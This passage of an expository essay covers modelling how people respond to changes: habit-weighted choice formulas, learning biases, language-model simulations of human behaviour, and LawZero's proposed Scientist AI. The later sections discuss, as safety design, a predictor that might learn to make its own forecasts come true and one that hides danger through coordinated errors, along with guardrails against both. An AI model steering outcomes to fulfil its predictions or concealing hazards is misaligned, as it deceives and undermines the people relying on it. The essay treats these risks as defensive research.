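A model can also treat departing from usual behaviour as a cost. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes this and the effort of deliberation as two examples of the same kind of trade-off. The resulting formula is

P(a) = h(a) × exp(U(a) / L) / Σ h(a′) × exp(U(a′) / L)

U(a) is utility, as before, and h(a) is the habit weight of action a, the probability that the agent would take it without considering the consequences. L sets the strength of habit. The formula gives the mix of actions that maximizes average utility minus L times a standard measure of how far the mix departs from habit. If L is very large, the agent follows habit. If all the habit weights are equal, the formula becomes the ordinary choice formula with b = 1/L.

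*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach in several games. The habit weights came from a neural network trained to imitate human players, so the method combined a goal-based model with a pattern-fitted one. The weights described what similar players usually do rather than one player's own habits. For chess and Go, the researchers used a standard search program that approximates the trade-off in the formula. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted a player's move.

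| Players | Imitation alone | Best mixture | Mixture with the weakest pull towards imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A little planning improved the predictions, but too much made them worse. The gains were small, but the chess networks had already learned from roughly 10 million games each, so planning had less to add. Planning improved predictions more for stronger chess players, who probably look further ahead.

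In Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players move at the same time, the mixture predicted people's moves about as well as imitation did, and better than planning without the habit weights. Against imitators, it scored 1.4 times as much as imitation did.

All these tests used new games played under the same rules. The test closest to a changed situation had the chess networks predict the moves of players stronger than those they had learned from, and planning helped even more there. A harder test would change how a piece moves and check whether the mixture still predicts people's play.

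### Two forecasts from the same commuters

The same formula can give almost any forecast if the modeller is free to choose the habit weights. In the earlier commuter example, the three routes take 20, 25 and 40 minutes and have shares of 72%, 27% and 1%. The formula reproduces these shares with L = 5 minutes and equal habit weights, but also with L = 25 minutes and habit weights of 67%, 30% and 3%.

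In both versions, making a route faster multiplies its weight by exp(minutes saved / L). Cutting the third route from 40 minutes to 15 saves 25 minutes, which multiplies its weight by exp(5), or about 148, in the first version and by exp(1), or about 2.7, in the second.

| Change | L = 5 minutes | L = 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The first route closes: share of the second | 95% | 95% |
| The second route is cut to 20 minutes: its share | 50% | 31% |
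| The third route is cut to 15 minutes: its share | 67% | 3.5% |

If the council had once made the second route five minutes faster, the commuters' response would have shown the modeller which value of L was closer to the truth. The modeller would need figures from soon after the change, because commuters who switch will gradually form new habits and the old weights will no longer apply. A larger survey of today's commuters wouldn't help the modeller choose between these versions, and neither would watching what happens when the first route closes.

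Jacob and colleagues had less of this problem because almost every chess game leads to new positions. They could test which strength of habit gave the best predictions in positions the network had not been trained on.

### Learning biases from data

A modeller could try to learn a bias from behaviour instead of choosing it in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, explain why behaviour alone isn't enough. Someone who always buys the soup might want soup and choose well, or might hate soup and always choose the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if the planning process can be anything, some process will make any goal fit the data.

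Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the modeller knows the agent's goals in some of those tasks or that the agent plans nearly perfectly. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around mazes containing rewards. Some agents were impatient like Alice or Beth, some saw only nearby rewards, and some misjudged risks. A neural network then learned how each agent planned, and the researchers used it to infer the agent's goals.

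They scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals. They also moved the maze walls, kept the rewards the same, and checked how well each method predicted the agents' moves. The table shows the results averaged over the twelve agents.

| How the method treated planning | Share of possible reward | Moves predicted after the walls moved |
|---|---|---|
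| Assumed it was perfect | 67% | 59% |
| Assumed it was good, with random errors | 80% | 59% |
| Learned it from tasks with known goals | 90% | 60% |
| Learned it together with the goals, starting from perfect planning | 86% | 61% |
| Learned it together with the goals, with no such starting point | 3% | 69% |

Learning the biases gave better estimates of the agents' goals than either fixed assumption. But the network planned less accurately than an exact planning program. When the agent planned perfectly, the exact program recovered 98% of the reward and the network only about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using the network was bigger than the benefit of learning the biases.

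The last column matters more for what-if questions, and it shows that the method that was worst at finding the agents' goals was the best at predicting their moves in the changed mazes. This is possible because errors about the goal and the planning process can cancel out, as when a model explains someone's choice of soup by saying that they hate soup and always choose the worst option. So a modeller who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to separate goals from biases correctly. Someone who wants to help the agent does, because a helper who wrongly believed that the agent hated soup would take it away.

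Later work inferred goals much more accurately by not modelling the planning at all. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network on examples of behaviour paired with the goals behind it, so that it could infer goals directly from new behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' mazes, the network recovered nearly all of the possible reward for every kind of agent. In a simulated robot task, it could infer where an object should go from gestures that only pointed the way.

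This method needs thousands of examples in which the goal is already known, and these are easy to get in a simulation but very hard to get from people. It also works only if new behaviour comes from the same kind of agent as the training examples, with the same biases. And inferring a biased person's goal isn't enough to predict what they will do next. A modeller who knows that Alice prefers the café still needs a model of her impatience to predict that she will stop for a donut.

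### When is a combination worth the extra parameters?

A combined model is most likely to outperform both of the models it combines when each captures something the other misses. This happened with the stronger chess players, and when researchers gave a theory of risky choice to a machine learning model. If one model is already right, the other adds little. For example, adding a habit to Hardwick and colleagues' model generally helped only after days of practice.

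A good fit is weak evidence for a combination that could have fitted almost any result. Suppose the third route is cut to 15 minutes and its share rises to 27%. Pure habit predicted 1% and pure replanning 67%. The mixture fits the result with L = 7.5 minutes, but it could have fitted any share above 1% with a different value of L. A different combination, in which 60% of commuters never reconsider and the rest replan, also fits the result. If the council had cut the route to 5 minutes instead, the mixture with L = 7.5 would predict a 59% share and the other combination 38%. The modeller would need to see the response to a second change to find out which combination is better.

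## Can language models predict how people respond to a change?

A modeller must turn a situation into numbers, such as prices, travel times or positions on a map, before using most of the models described so far. A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word in a large collection of text, needs only a written description. The canteen manager could type that Maria usually buys the soup at £4 but that it now costs £8, then ask what she will have for lunch.

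A language model's training makes it pattern-fitted, but it may also learn something like a goal-based or mechanistic model, though nobody designs it to. Working out what a woman wants helps it predict the next line of a story about her saving for a house, and knowing a commuter's habits helps it predict the next entry in the commuter's diary.

The network may also have learned only how people describe their behaviour. Suppose 70% of soup buyers say they would stop buying it at £8, but only 40% stop when the price rises to £8, because many keep buying it out of habit. A network that had learned what people say would predict 70%. Many tests of language models compare them with surveys, which wouldn't reveal this mistake because 70% of respondents would also say they would stop.

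### Training on ten million choices

One remedy is to train a language model on what people did. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama, Meta's language model, on 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The experiments contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, in tasks that included gambles, memory tests and the two-step task. The training scored only the model's predictions of participants' responses, so the resulting model, also called Centaur, learned to predict choices and not the wording of the instructions.

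The researchers tested Centaur on a tenth of the participants, whom they had held back from training, and on experiments it hadn't trained on. Each model's score converts into the typical probability (the geometric mean) it gave to what a person actually chose.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' model of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
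| Two-step task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A choice between three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

The psychologists' models included prospect theory and several learning rules, so the test partly compared Centaur with proposed mechanisms. Centaur predicted new people's choices better than these models did in all but one of the familiar experiments.

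The new experiments were more like the training data than they may appear. The second row replaced the spaceships in the training data with magic carpets but kept the same game. In the third row, the psychologists' model did barely better than guessing, which would give each option 33%, so it was a weak baseline. Centaur's training data also included similar tasks with two options and with more than three, so using three options was a small change. The reasoning questions came from a new field, but they were based on the American law school admission test, whose questions usually have five options. If these did too, guessing would have done about as well as Centaur.

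Centaur also received each participant's earlier choices as input before it predicted the next one, so it could have scored well without using the instructions. If someone has pressed the left button in 18 of the last 20 rounds, a model can predict the next press without any information about what the buttons do. To check, a researcher could keep the record of choices but change the instructions, for example by telling players to try to lose points. A model that still predicted the old choices would be useless for forecasting how people respond to new payoffs.

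The researchers ran a few simulations in which Centaur continued from its own choices. On the two-step task, some simulated players planned, some repeated winning choices and others mixed the two, as real players do. Centaur's internal activity was also better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of people doing this task.

Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether its performance supports that interpretation. The network that predicted planetary orbits without learning Newton's law of gravity also gives reason for caution. The brain scans provide some evidence beyond the choices themselves, but two quite different processes could show similar activity just because both keep track of whether the player has just won.

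### Putting a theory in the instructions

A researcher can also leave the network unchanged and write a theory of behaviour into the prompt, the text it receives. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) uses an example to show why the theory matters. Suppose people who can share $20 with a stranger give away between $6 and $9. A language model told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 will match them, and one told "You are self-interested but fair" may match them too. If the sum to share is then cut to $5, only the second instruction still makes sense, because the model can't offer $6 or more out of $5.

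They started with a game in which two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20, and a player who asks for one less than the other gets a bonus. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. The researchers wrote instructions for different depths of this reasoning and looked for the mixture that best matched the choices of fewer than 200 real players. Each simulated player was therefore a goal-based model with a limit on how many steps it reasoned.

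They also tried instructions with no relevant theory, such as telling the model to act like a historical figure or a certain personality type. These instructions sometimes matched people's choices in one version of the game but failed in others. In four new games with different ranges of numbers, the theory-based instructions cut the prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with no special instructions.

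For a larger test, Manning and Horton varied the rules to define 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 of them at random and had 4,500 people each play one. They had settled on the instructions months before they designed these games. In the average game, the theory-guided simulation assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the same language model without the theory.

With a theory in its instructions, the language model also predicted people's choices better than two theories used without a language model. It gave those choices 1.38 times as much probability as a Nash equilibrium, a purely goal-based prediction in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The ratio was 1.48 for a cognitive hierarchy model, which assumes that people reason to different depths. That model is close to the theory in the instructions, so the language model seems to have added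 something, perhaps information about how people interpret the rules of an unfamiliar game. The combination predicted better than either part alone, as also happened when theories of gambling choices were combined with machine learning.

The researchers drew the games at random, so their result should hold for the other 880,000 or so games, but not necessarily for anything else. Each person was playing a game for the first time, so the test can't show whether these instructions would help predict habitual behaviour. The test used GPT-4o, which is now old, and a newer language model may need less help from a theory.

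### Forecasting experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. For each experiment, the researchers described imaginary participants and what each would read, then asked GPT-4 how each would answer the survey. They took the difference between the average answers of two simulated groups as the predicted effect. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 is the maximum.

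A language model's training data may include the results it is supposed to predict. Hewitt and colleagues therefore looked separately at unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, and found a correlation of 0.90 between its predictions and the results. The final version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), reports that correlations also stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before the training data ended. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts.

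But predictions can correlate highly with the real effects and still be the wrong size. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, but every prediction is double the real effect. GPT-4 made roughly this mistake, according to Bickley, an economist who reviewed the study. Someone choosing between messages could rely on the ranking, but someone deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost would need to correct the size first. Bickley also says that averaging GPT-4's forecasts with human ones gave better results than using either alone.

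Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once, and found lower correlations. The German newspaper taz, in *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, describes these as studies with field experiments, which usually measure what people do rather than what they say. The correlations may have been lower because GPT-4 had mostly learned how people talk, or because the effects were harder to predict, since expert forecasters did no better than GPT-4 on these studies.

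*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports the strictest recent test that guards against leaked results. It gave language models the plans that economists register before an experiment, and compared the forecasts only with results released after each model's training data ended. The comparison covered 3,068 effects from 39 papers. More capable models seemed to forecast better, but they were tested on fewer results because fewer had come out since their training data ended. Plans like these often state what the researchers expect to find, so a model could do well partly by repeating the researchers' guess.

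Forecasts are less reliable for interactions, where the size of one effect depends on another factor, such as a price rise that puts off new staff more than long-serving staff. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, used three earlier language models to repeat 156 published experiments. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, even though their training data may have included some of the original papers.

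Training on past experiments can help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained language models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. The best model's predictions for entirely new studies were 36% better aligned with people's answers.

### A price in a prompt

Suppose someone asks a language model, "The soup in your canteen costs £8. Do you buy it?" The question doesn't specify the kind of canteen, so the model's answer depends on what kind usually charges £8 for soup.

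In a hypothetical example, half of canteens are ordinary and half are expensive. Nine in ten ordinary canteens charge £4 for soup and the rest charge £8, while nine in ten expensive canteens charge £8 and the rest charge £4. The table shows how many customers buy soup.

| | Soup at £4 | Soup at £8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary canteen | 50% | 10% |
| Expensive canteen | 90% | 60% |
| All canteens that charge this price | 54% | 55% |

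Doubling the price of soup from £4 to £8 puts off many customers in both kinds of canteen. Yet a language model that had learned these figures perfectly would answer 54% for soup at £4 and 55% for soup at £8, which suggests that price makes almost no difference. The 55% is P(buys soup | £8), the correct share for canteens that already charge £8. The manager of an ordinary canteen wants to know what share of customers would buy soup there if the price were raised to £8, which is P(buys soup | do(£8)), or 10%.

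In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) found this problem with real groceries. They set 11 prices for each of 40 products, from zero to twice the usual price, and asked a small version of GPT-4o to fill in details missing from the prompt. As a product's price rose, the model gave higher prices for a competing product and for the customer's last purchase of the same product, and more days until the product expired. In a real experiment, changing the price tag would not affect any of these.

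The researchers then asked the model and about 1,000 Americans whether they would buy each product. Fewer people said yes as the price rose, while the model's share of yes answers first rose with the price and then fell.

Describing the customer in more detail improved the answers but didn't remove the problem. A researcher could also state the competing product's price, but that price may then affect the model's answers more than it affects real shoppers, who often don't check it.

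Every model Gui and Toubia tested, including newer ones that reason before answering, made better predictions when told about the experiment and that the researchers were varying the price. In the canteen example, a model that accounted for the price being set at random would no longer use the price to infer the kind of canteen. It would predict 70% at £4 and 35% at £8, the averages of the two kinds. This is the right effect across all canteens. To forecast sales in one canteen, the manager would still have to describe it.

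A more capable model would not solve the problem by itself, because the problem comes from the question. It may be smaller in survey experiments, since a message about climate policy reveals little about the person who reads it, whereas a price reveals a lot about the shop.

Comparing a model's answers with people's ordinary behaviour won't catch this kind of error either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that models with equally realistic simulated answers could differ widely in how well they predicted an experiment's effect. When the researchers chose prompts by how closely the simulated answers matched those of people who had not received the treatment, the predictions of the effect became less accurate. Gui and Toubia cite a similar result from 11 behavioural economics experiments, in which simulations predicted individuals' answers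 accurately but reproduced only about half of the effects.

Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study which found that "digital twins", simulations of particular people, don't yet replicate those people's views. A digital twin of Maria would therefore be a poor basis for saying what she would have done last Tuesday.

### When an action looks like a clue

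An action mentioned in a prompt can mislead a language model in the same way a price can. Suppose Maria has salad only because the canteen has run out of everything else. If the prompt leaves out that reason, a model may predict that she will skip dessert, because people who choose salad are often watching what they eat.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, and so always makes a profit by buying before a rise and selling before a fall. A model learns from records of these trades, which don't include what the trader knew. It correctly predicts that the trader will profit after buying. If the model then imitates the trader and picks "buy" at random, it still predicts a profit, although the share is just as likely to fall. A forecaster who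 asked the model what would happen if the trader's employer ordered a purchase could get the same wrong answer. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model's predictions about the trader's own decisions are already right.

A related error affects predictions about people who plan. In another of their examples, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a diamond but picking a heart later always loses, and starting with a heart wins half the time. Among players who pick at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, because few of those who started with a diamond went on to pick two more. A model trained on these players and asked to play like a winner starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. A goal-based model would predict that a good planner starts with a diamond.

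Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results eventually removes both errors. This suits someone building a trading program, but a forecaster wants to know what people will do, which can't be learned from the model's own trades. The nearest equivalent for the forecaster would be to train the model on experiments in which researchers randomly assigned what people paid or did, and to note the random assignment in each record.

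## What would a Scientist AI have to learn to answer what-if questions about people?

If a city asks a language model how many drivers would take a free bus, the model may give the share who say they would. LawZero's proposed Scientist AI would also learn largely from human records, but its developers would train it to estimate whether statements are true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the main account of the design.

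The system has two main parts, a predictor and an explainer. The predictor takes a statement, along with any background information, and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it gives a 5% probability to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The explainer suggests other statements that might help, such as possible causes. The predictor estimates how probable each one is, and the system averages over them to improve its answer. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, call the two parts the estimator and the generator. They would let the generator suggest misleading ideas because the estimator checks them.

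Ideally, the predictor's answer is an average over every theory of the world:

P(statement | data) = Σ P(statement | theory) × P(theory | data)

A theory gets more weight if it explains the training data well and if it is short. No computer could calculate the weighted sum over theories exactly, so a neural network would approximate it. LawZero's 2026 papers set out requirements and arguments for such a system, and in March Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way.

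### What people say and what is true

Suppose the city surveys its drivers, and Sam replies, "I'd take the bus if it were free." LawZero would record only that Sam said this in that survey on that date, a step it calls contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results enter the training data as facts. Everything else enters as a "communication act", with its source and date.

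Whenever someone makes a claim, the explainer must count the claim's truth among the possible reasons they made it. Sam may have answered as he did because he really would switch, or because he wants to seem green. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), gives an author's intentions as an example of a cause other than the claim's truth.

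Suppose 10 in every 100 drivers would switch, and 9 of those 10 say so in a survey. Of the other 90, 27 also say they would switch. Then 36 drivers say they would switch, but only 9 of them, or 25%, actually would. To learn that percentage, the system would need records of what people said and what the same people later did. Contextualization distinguishes what people say from what they do, but it can't supply missing records of what they did.

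LawZero treats goals in a similar way. "Red is the best colour" is neither true nor false, so the data would record that somebody said it. It can be true that this person prefers red, but nobody can observe the preference directly. Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and write that we can generally only infer their probability. So even a perfect predictor might be unable to determine with certainty whether Sam likes driving.

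### Causes and interventions

The theories are structural causal models. One theory might give drivers a rule that compares the car with the bus, and another might give them a rule that repeats yesterday's choice. LawZero doesn't prescribe either kind. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues expected a system with limited computing power to prefer theories that require little computation to make predictions. Chemists rarely start from quantum physics for the same reason. Such a system would therefore probably describe drivers by their goals and habits rather than by their neurons.

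Bengio and colleagues require every future event to follow a rule that already governed some past event, just as the same laws of physics apply to both. Whether a rule about people meets this requirement depends on how it is written. "One commuter in ten takes the bus" may have held for years at a fare of £2 and fail when the fare is zero. "Commuters weigh money against time" might still hold, and so might "commuters repeat yesterday's journey unless something interrupts them". The requirement assumes that some lasting rule exists, but the records may not be enough to identify it.

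The city's question about free buses is interventional. Bengio and colleagues propose to train the predictor on statements that explicitly mark interventions. The formal language in their paper doesn't yet include such statements, and they leave adding them to future work. They specifically require the predictor to handle the publication of its own predictions as an intervention.

They also point out that their system couldn't distinguish some causal models, such as one in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and its reverse. That ambiguity is harmless, but it would matter much more to the city if the system couldn't distinguish people who drive out of preference from people who drive out of habit.

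### If a city made its buses free, how many drivers would switch?

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest asking a Scientist AI whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions, but they don't list what it would have to know about people to answer. The list below is an inference from research on human behaviour, not a LawZero claim.

| What the system would have to learn | Data that could supply it |
|---|---|
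| Goals: how drivers value money, time and comfort | Travel choices made at different prices and journey times, ideally varied at random |
| Options: who has a bus that gets them to work on time | Timetables, working hours, and home and work locations |
| Beliefs: how long drivers think the bus takes | Surveys of drivers' estimates, compared with real journey times |
| Habits: who reconsiders how to travel | Records of the same people before and after a strike, a road closure or a house move |
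| Attention: who hears that the buses are free | Surveys after earlier fare changes, and trials that inform only some drivers |
| Reactions to a published forecast | Trials that show different forecasts to different groups |

Suppose buses become free. Of 100,000 people who drive to work, 40,000 have a suitable bus, and 12,000 of those would switch to it if everyone knew the facts and compared their options. But a third of the 12,000 wrongly believe that the bus is very slow, which leaves 8,000. Three-quarters of these hear about the change, and half of those reconsider their routine. So 3,000 people switch, or 3% of drivers, while a model that included only people's goals and options would have predicted 12%.

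The details matter if the city wants more people to switch. Correcting the false beliefs would raise the figure to 4.5%, and making sure everyone heard about the change would raise it to 4%. Ticket sales after the change would show that few people had switched, but not why the other 9,000 hadn't.

Records from cities that already have free buses would help, but those cities may differ in other ways that affect driving, just as canteens that charge £8 for soup differ from those that charge £4. Before-and-after records from one city would reduce this problem. A trial that gave free passes to randomly chosen drivers would reduce it further, although it couldn't show how crowded the buses would get if everyone travelled free.

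### When a forecast changes the result

If newspapers report that thousands of drivers are about to take the bus, some drivers may expect crowds and stay in their cars. Researchers call this performative prediction. Fornasiere and colleagues count the Lucas critique as one version of it.

Suppose 3% of drivers would switch if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast puts off half a percentage point of drivers. If the city publishes 3%, only 1.5% will switch. If it publishes 2%, then 2% will switch and the forecast will be right. Bengio and colleagues write the condition for a consistent forecast as

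q = Q(y | x, do(forecast = q))

Here Q is the predictor's probability, x is the background information and y is the statement in question. The system only gives probabilities, so the city can get the expected share of drivers who will switch by letting y be "a driver chosen at random will switch".

Sometimes more than one forecast is consistent. If the bus company plans its services around the forecast, a forecast of 1% might lead to no new buses and 1% of drivers switching, while a forecast of 5% might lead to many new buses and 5% switching. Choosing between these forecasts means choosing what happens in the city. Bengio and colleagues would leave this choice to the scaffold, which is ordinary program code that surrounds the predictor and follows explicit rules people can audit. The scaffold might choose the forecast with the lower risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing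 the forecast that is least committal about the future.

There may also be no forecast that stays correct once it is published. Suppose any forecast above 2% leads to headlines about packed buses, so that only 1% switch, while 3% switch after a forecast of 2% or less. The scaffold would then publish 2%, the forecast with the smallest error.

LawZero doesn't want the predictor to learn to make its own forecasts come true. It gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. LawZero therefore requires that training never reward the predictor for what happens as a result of its answers, a property it calls consequence invariance. If the city later counts how many drivers switched, developers could add the count to a new version's training data as one more record to explain.

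During training, developers would ask only questions such as "If you were to answer 2%, how probable would it be that a driver switched?", with different answers in place of 2%. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately is an open problem. The questions are really interventional questions about an answer the system might give, not individual counterfactuals.

Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy cases in which a forecast affects its own result and adding the outcomes to the training data. These cases could teach the system how such effects work in general, but probably not how many drivers a headline about crowded buses would put off. Another approach, from the 2025 proposal, is to ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. In this example the answer would be 3%, which would be wrong once a newspaper printed it.

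### Averaging over habit and preference

Suppose the city has always charged £2 for the bus, and two theories explain its travel records equally well. In one, drivers know the facts and compare the car with the bus every morning. In the other, most drivers repeat what they did yesterday. The first theory predicts that 12% of drivers will switch if buses become free, and the second predicts 3%. If the system gives the theories equal weight, its average prediction is 7.5%, and a city that plans for that number will order far too many buses or far too few. The city would learn more by asking for the probability that at least 5% will switch, because the answer, 50%, would make the uncertainty obvious.

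More records at £2 wouldn't distinguish the two theories, but a trial could. If the city gave free passes to 500 randomly chosen drivers, about 60 would switch under the first theory and about 15 under the second. But Fornasiere and colleagues write that the system "rests in that ambiguity" rather than seeking an experiment. They don't want it to have a drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world.

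Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal gave the system a larger part in research. It would identify the experiments likely to be most informative, and people would run them. A trial that revealed which of two equally probable theories was right would provide one bit of information. Another count of passengers at £2 would provide none, because both theories predict the same count.

The two positions are compatible if the system compares experiments only when someone asks it to, and people decide whether to run them. The July 2026 paper likewise leaves active research to people or the scaffold. For questions about habits, though, the evidence on human prediction suggests people would need to run experiments often, or find events, such as strikes, that can serve as experiments.

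The simplicity rule could also hide the problem. In the 2025 proposal, each extra bit needed to write down a theory halves its initial weight. If the habit theory takes ten more bits than the goal-based one and explains the city's records no better, it gets at most 1/1,024 of the goal-based theory's weight. The forecast is then almost exactly 12%, with hardly any sign of doubt about that figure. This is a real possibility because a goal is often a very short description of behaviour.

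Data from other settings could correct this. A habit rule would make up for its extra length if it also explained how London commuters behaved after the Underground strike and how students behaved after changing university. A system trained only on ordinary days might never give habits enough weight. LawZero reports no test of this, so this is an inference from how the system would weight theories.

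### Questions that public users couldn't ask

Fornasiere and colleagues hope that two restrictions might be enough to make the system safe for public use. Users could ask only about facts, and could not ask about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.

Taken literally, the second restriction would also block the question about free buses, since drivers are agents. A user could still ask whether free buses would reduce carbon emissions, but the system couldn't answer this well without estimating how many drivers would switch to the bus. So it would still have to learn to predict what drivers do, even though the restriction would stop it from reporting those predictions.

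The system's safety check also depends on forecasts of human behaviour. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail compares the probability of harm with and without the release. LawZero's example is a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The guardrail has to estimate what might happen once the user knows the answer, which depends partly on what the user wants to do and can do.

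Habits and biases can also matter. Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where harm could build up over many conversations, each leaving the user more vulnerable. Suppose the chatbot is about to advise a lonely man to see less of his friends. If the guardrail models him as weighing the advice sensibly, it might estimate a 1% chance of serious harm whether or not he receives it. If it has learned how readily lonely people follow such advice, it might estimate a 3% chance if he receives it.

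The second guardrail measures the change in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Going from 1% to 3% raises them by about 1.1. If the limit were 0.5, the second guardrail would block the advice and the first would let it through.

Bengio and colleagues argue that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that hides danger through many coordinated errors. Their argument doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, or establish whether the data are good enough to reveal every hazard. LawZero's press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also excludes one-off honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. A guardrail could therefore have no hidden goals and still misjudge how a lonely man would respond to advice.

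A guardrail based on harm would probably suit the bus question better than a ban on questions about agents, because it could allow a harmless forecast about drivers and still block the chemist's recipe.

### Can a system learn causes without acting?

Some critics argue that a Scientist AI can't learn to answer what-if questions about people without making causal assumptions. LawZero's design does include causal assumptions. For example, Bengio and colleagues exclude models in which an effect comes before its cause. But this often isn't enough to identify the cause. If petrol prices rose just before a city cut its bus fares, both changes came before the increase in passengers, and either could have caused it.

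Under this design, the system can also learn from other people's experiments. Bengio and colleagues expect the training data to include medical studies and repeated measurements. The system can learn from a trial of free passes that it did not run, if the records show who received a pass and that recipients were chosen at random. The critics' point is strongest when nobody has tried anything similar.

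Critics also expect LawZero to fall behind companies whose systems can explore for themselves. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold could search databases, run simulations and use other tools while the predictor stays free of goals. The system could then gather information, but perhaps not as quickly as its competitors. Any delay might hardly matter in a bus trial, because finding out whether drivers change their habits takes months, whoever runs the trial.

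Another criticism is that a system without goals can still give dangerous advice. Asked how to cure cancer, it might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent. LawZero would use the guardrail to handle harmful requests, but the guardrail would have to recognise that the plan is dangerous and predict whether someone would carry it out.

Bengio and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal that matters especially for questions about people. Outside mathematics and formal science, most of the training data would be things people said or wrote, so the predictor might treat "Sam would take a free bus" as if it meant "Sam would say that he'd take a free bus". They reply that the explainer must always consider separately whether a claim is true, and that one fact can often explain many people's statements more simply than a separate explanation for each. They call this an assumption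 that needs testing, and suggest comparing the system's answers about a claim with its answers about people making that claim.

The city could run such a test on its drivers. In the survey example, the system should predict that 36% will say they would switch and that 10% will actually switch. If it predicted 36% for both, it would probably have learned how drivers talk about buses but not how they choose to travel.
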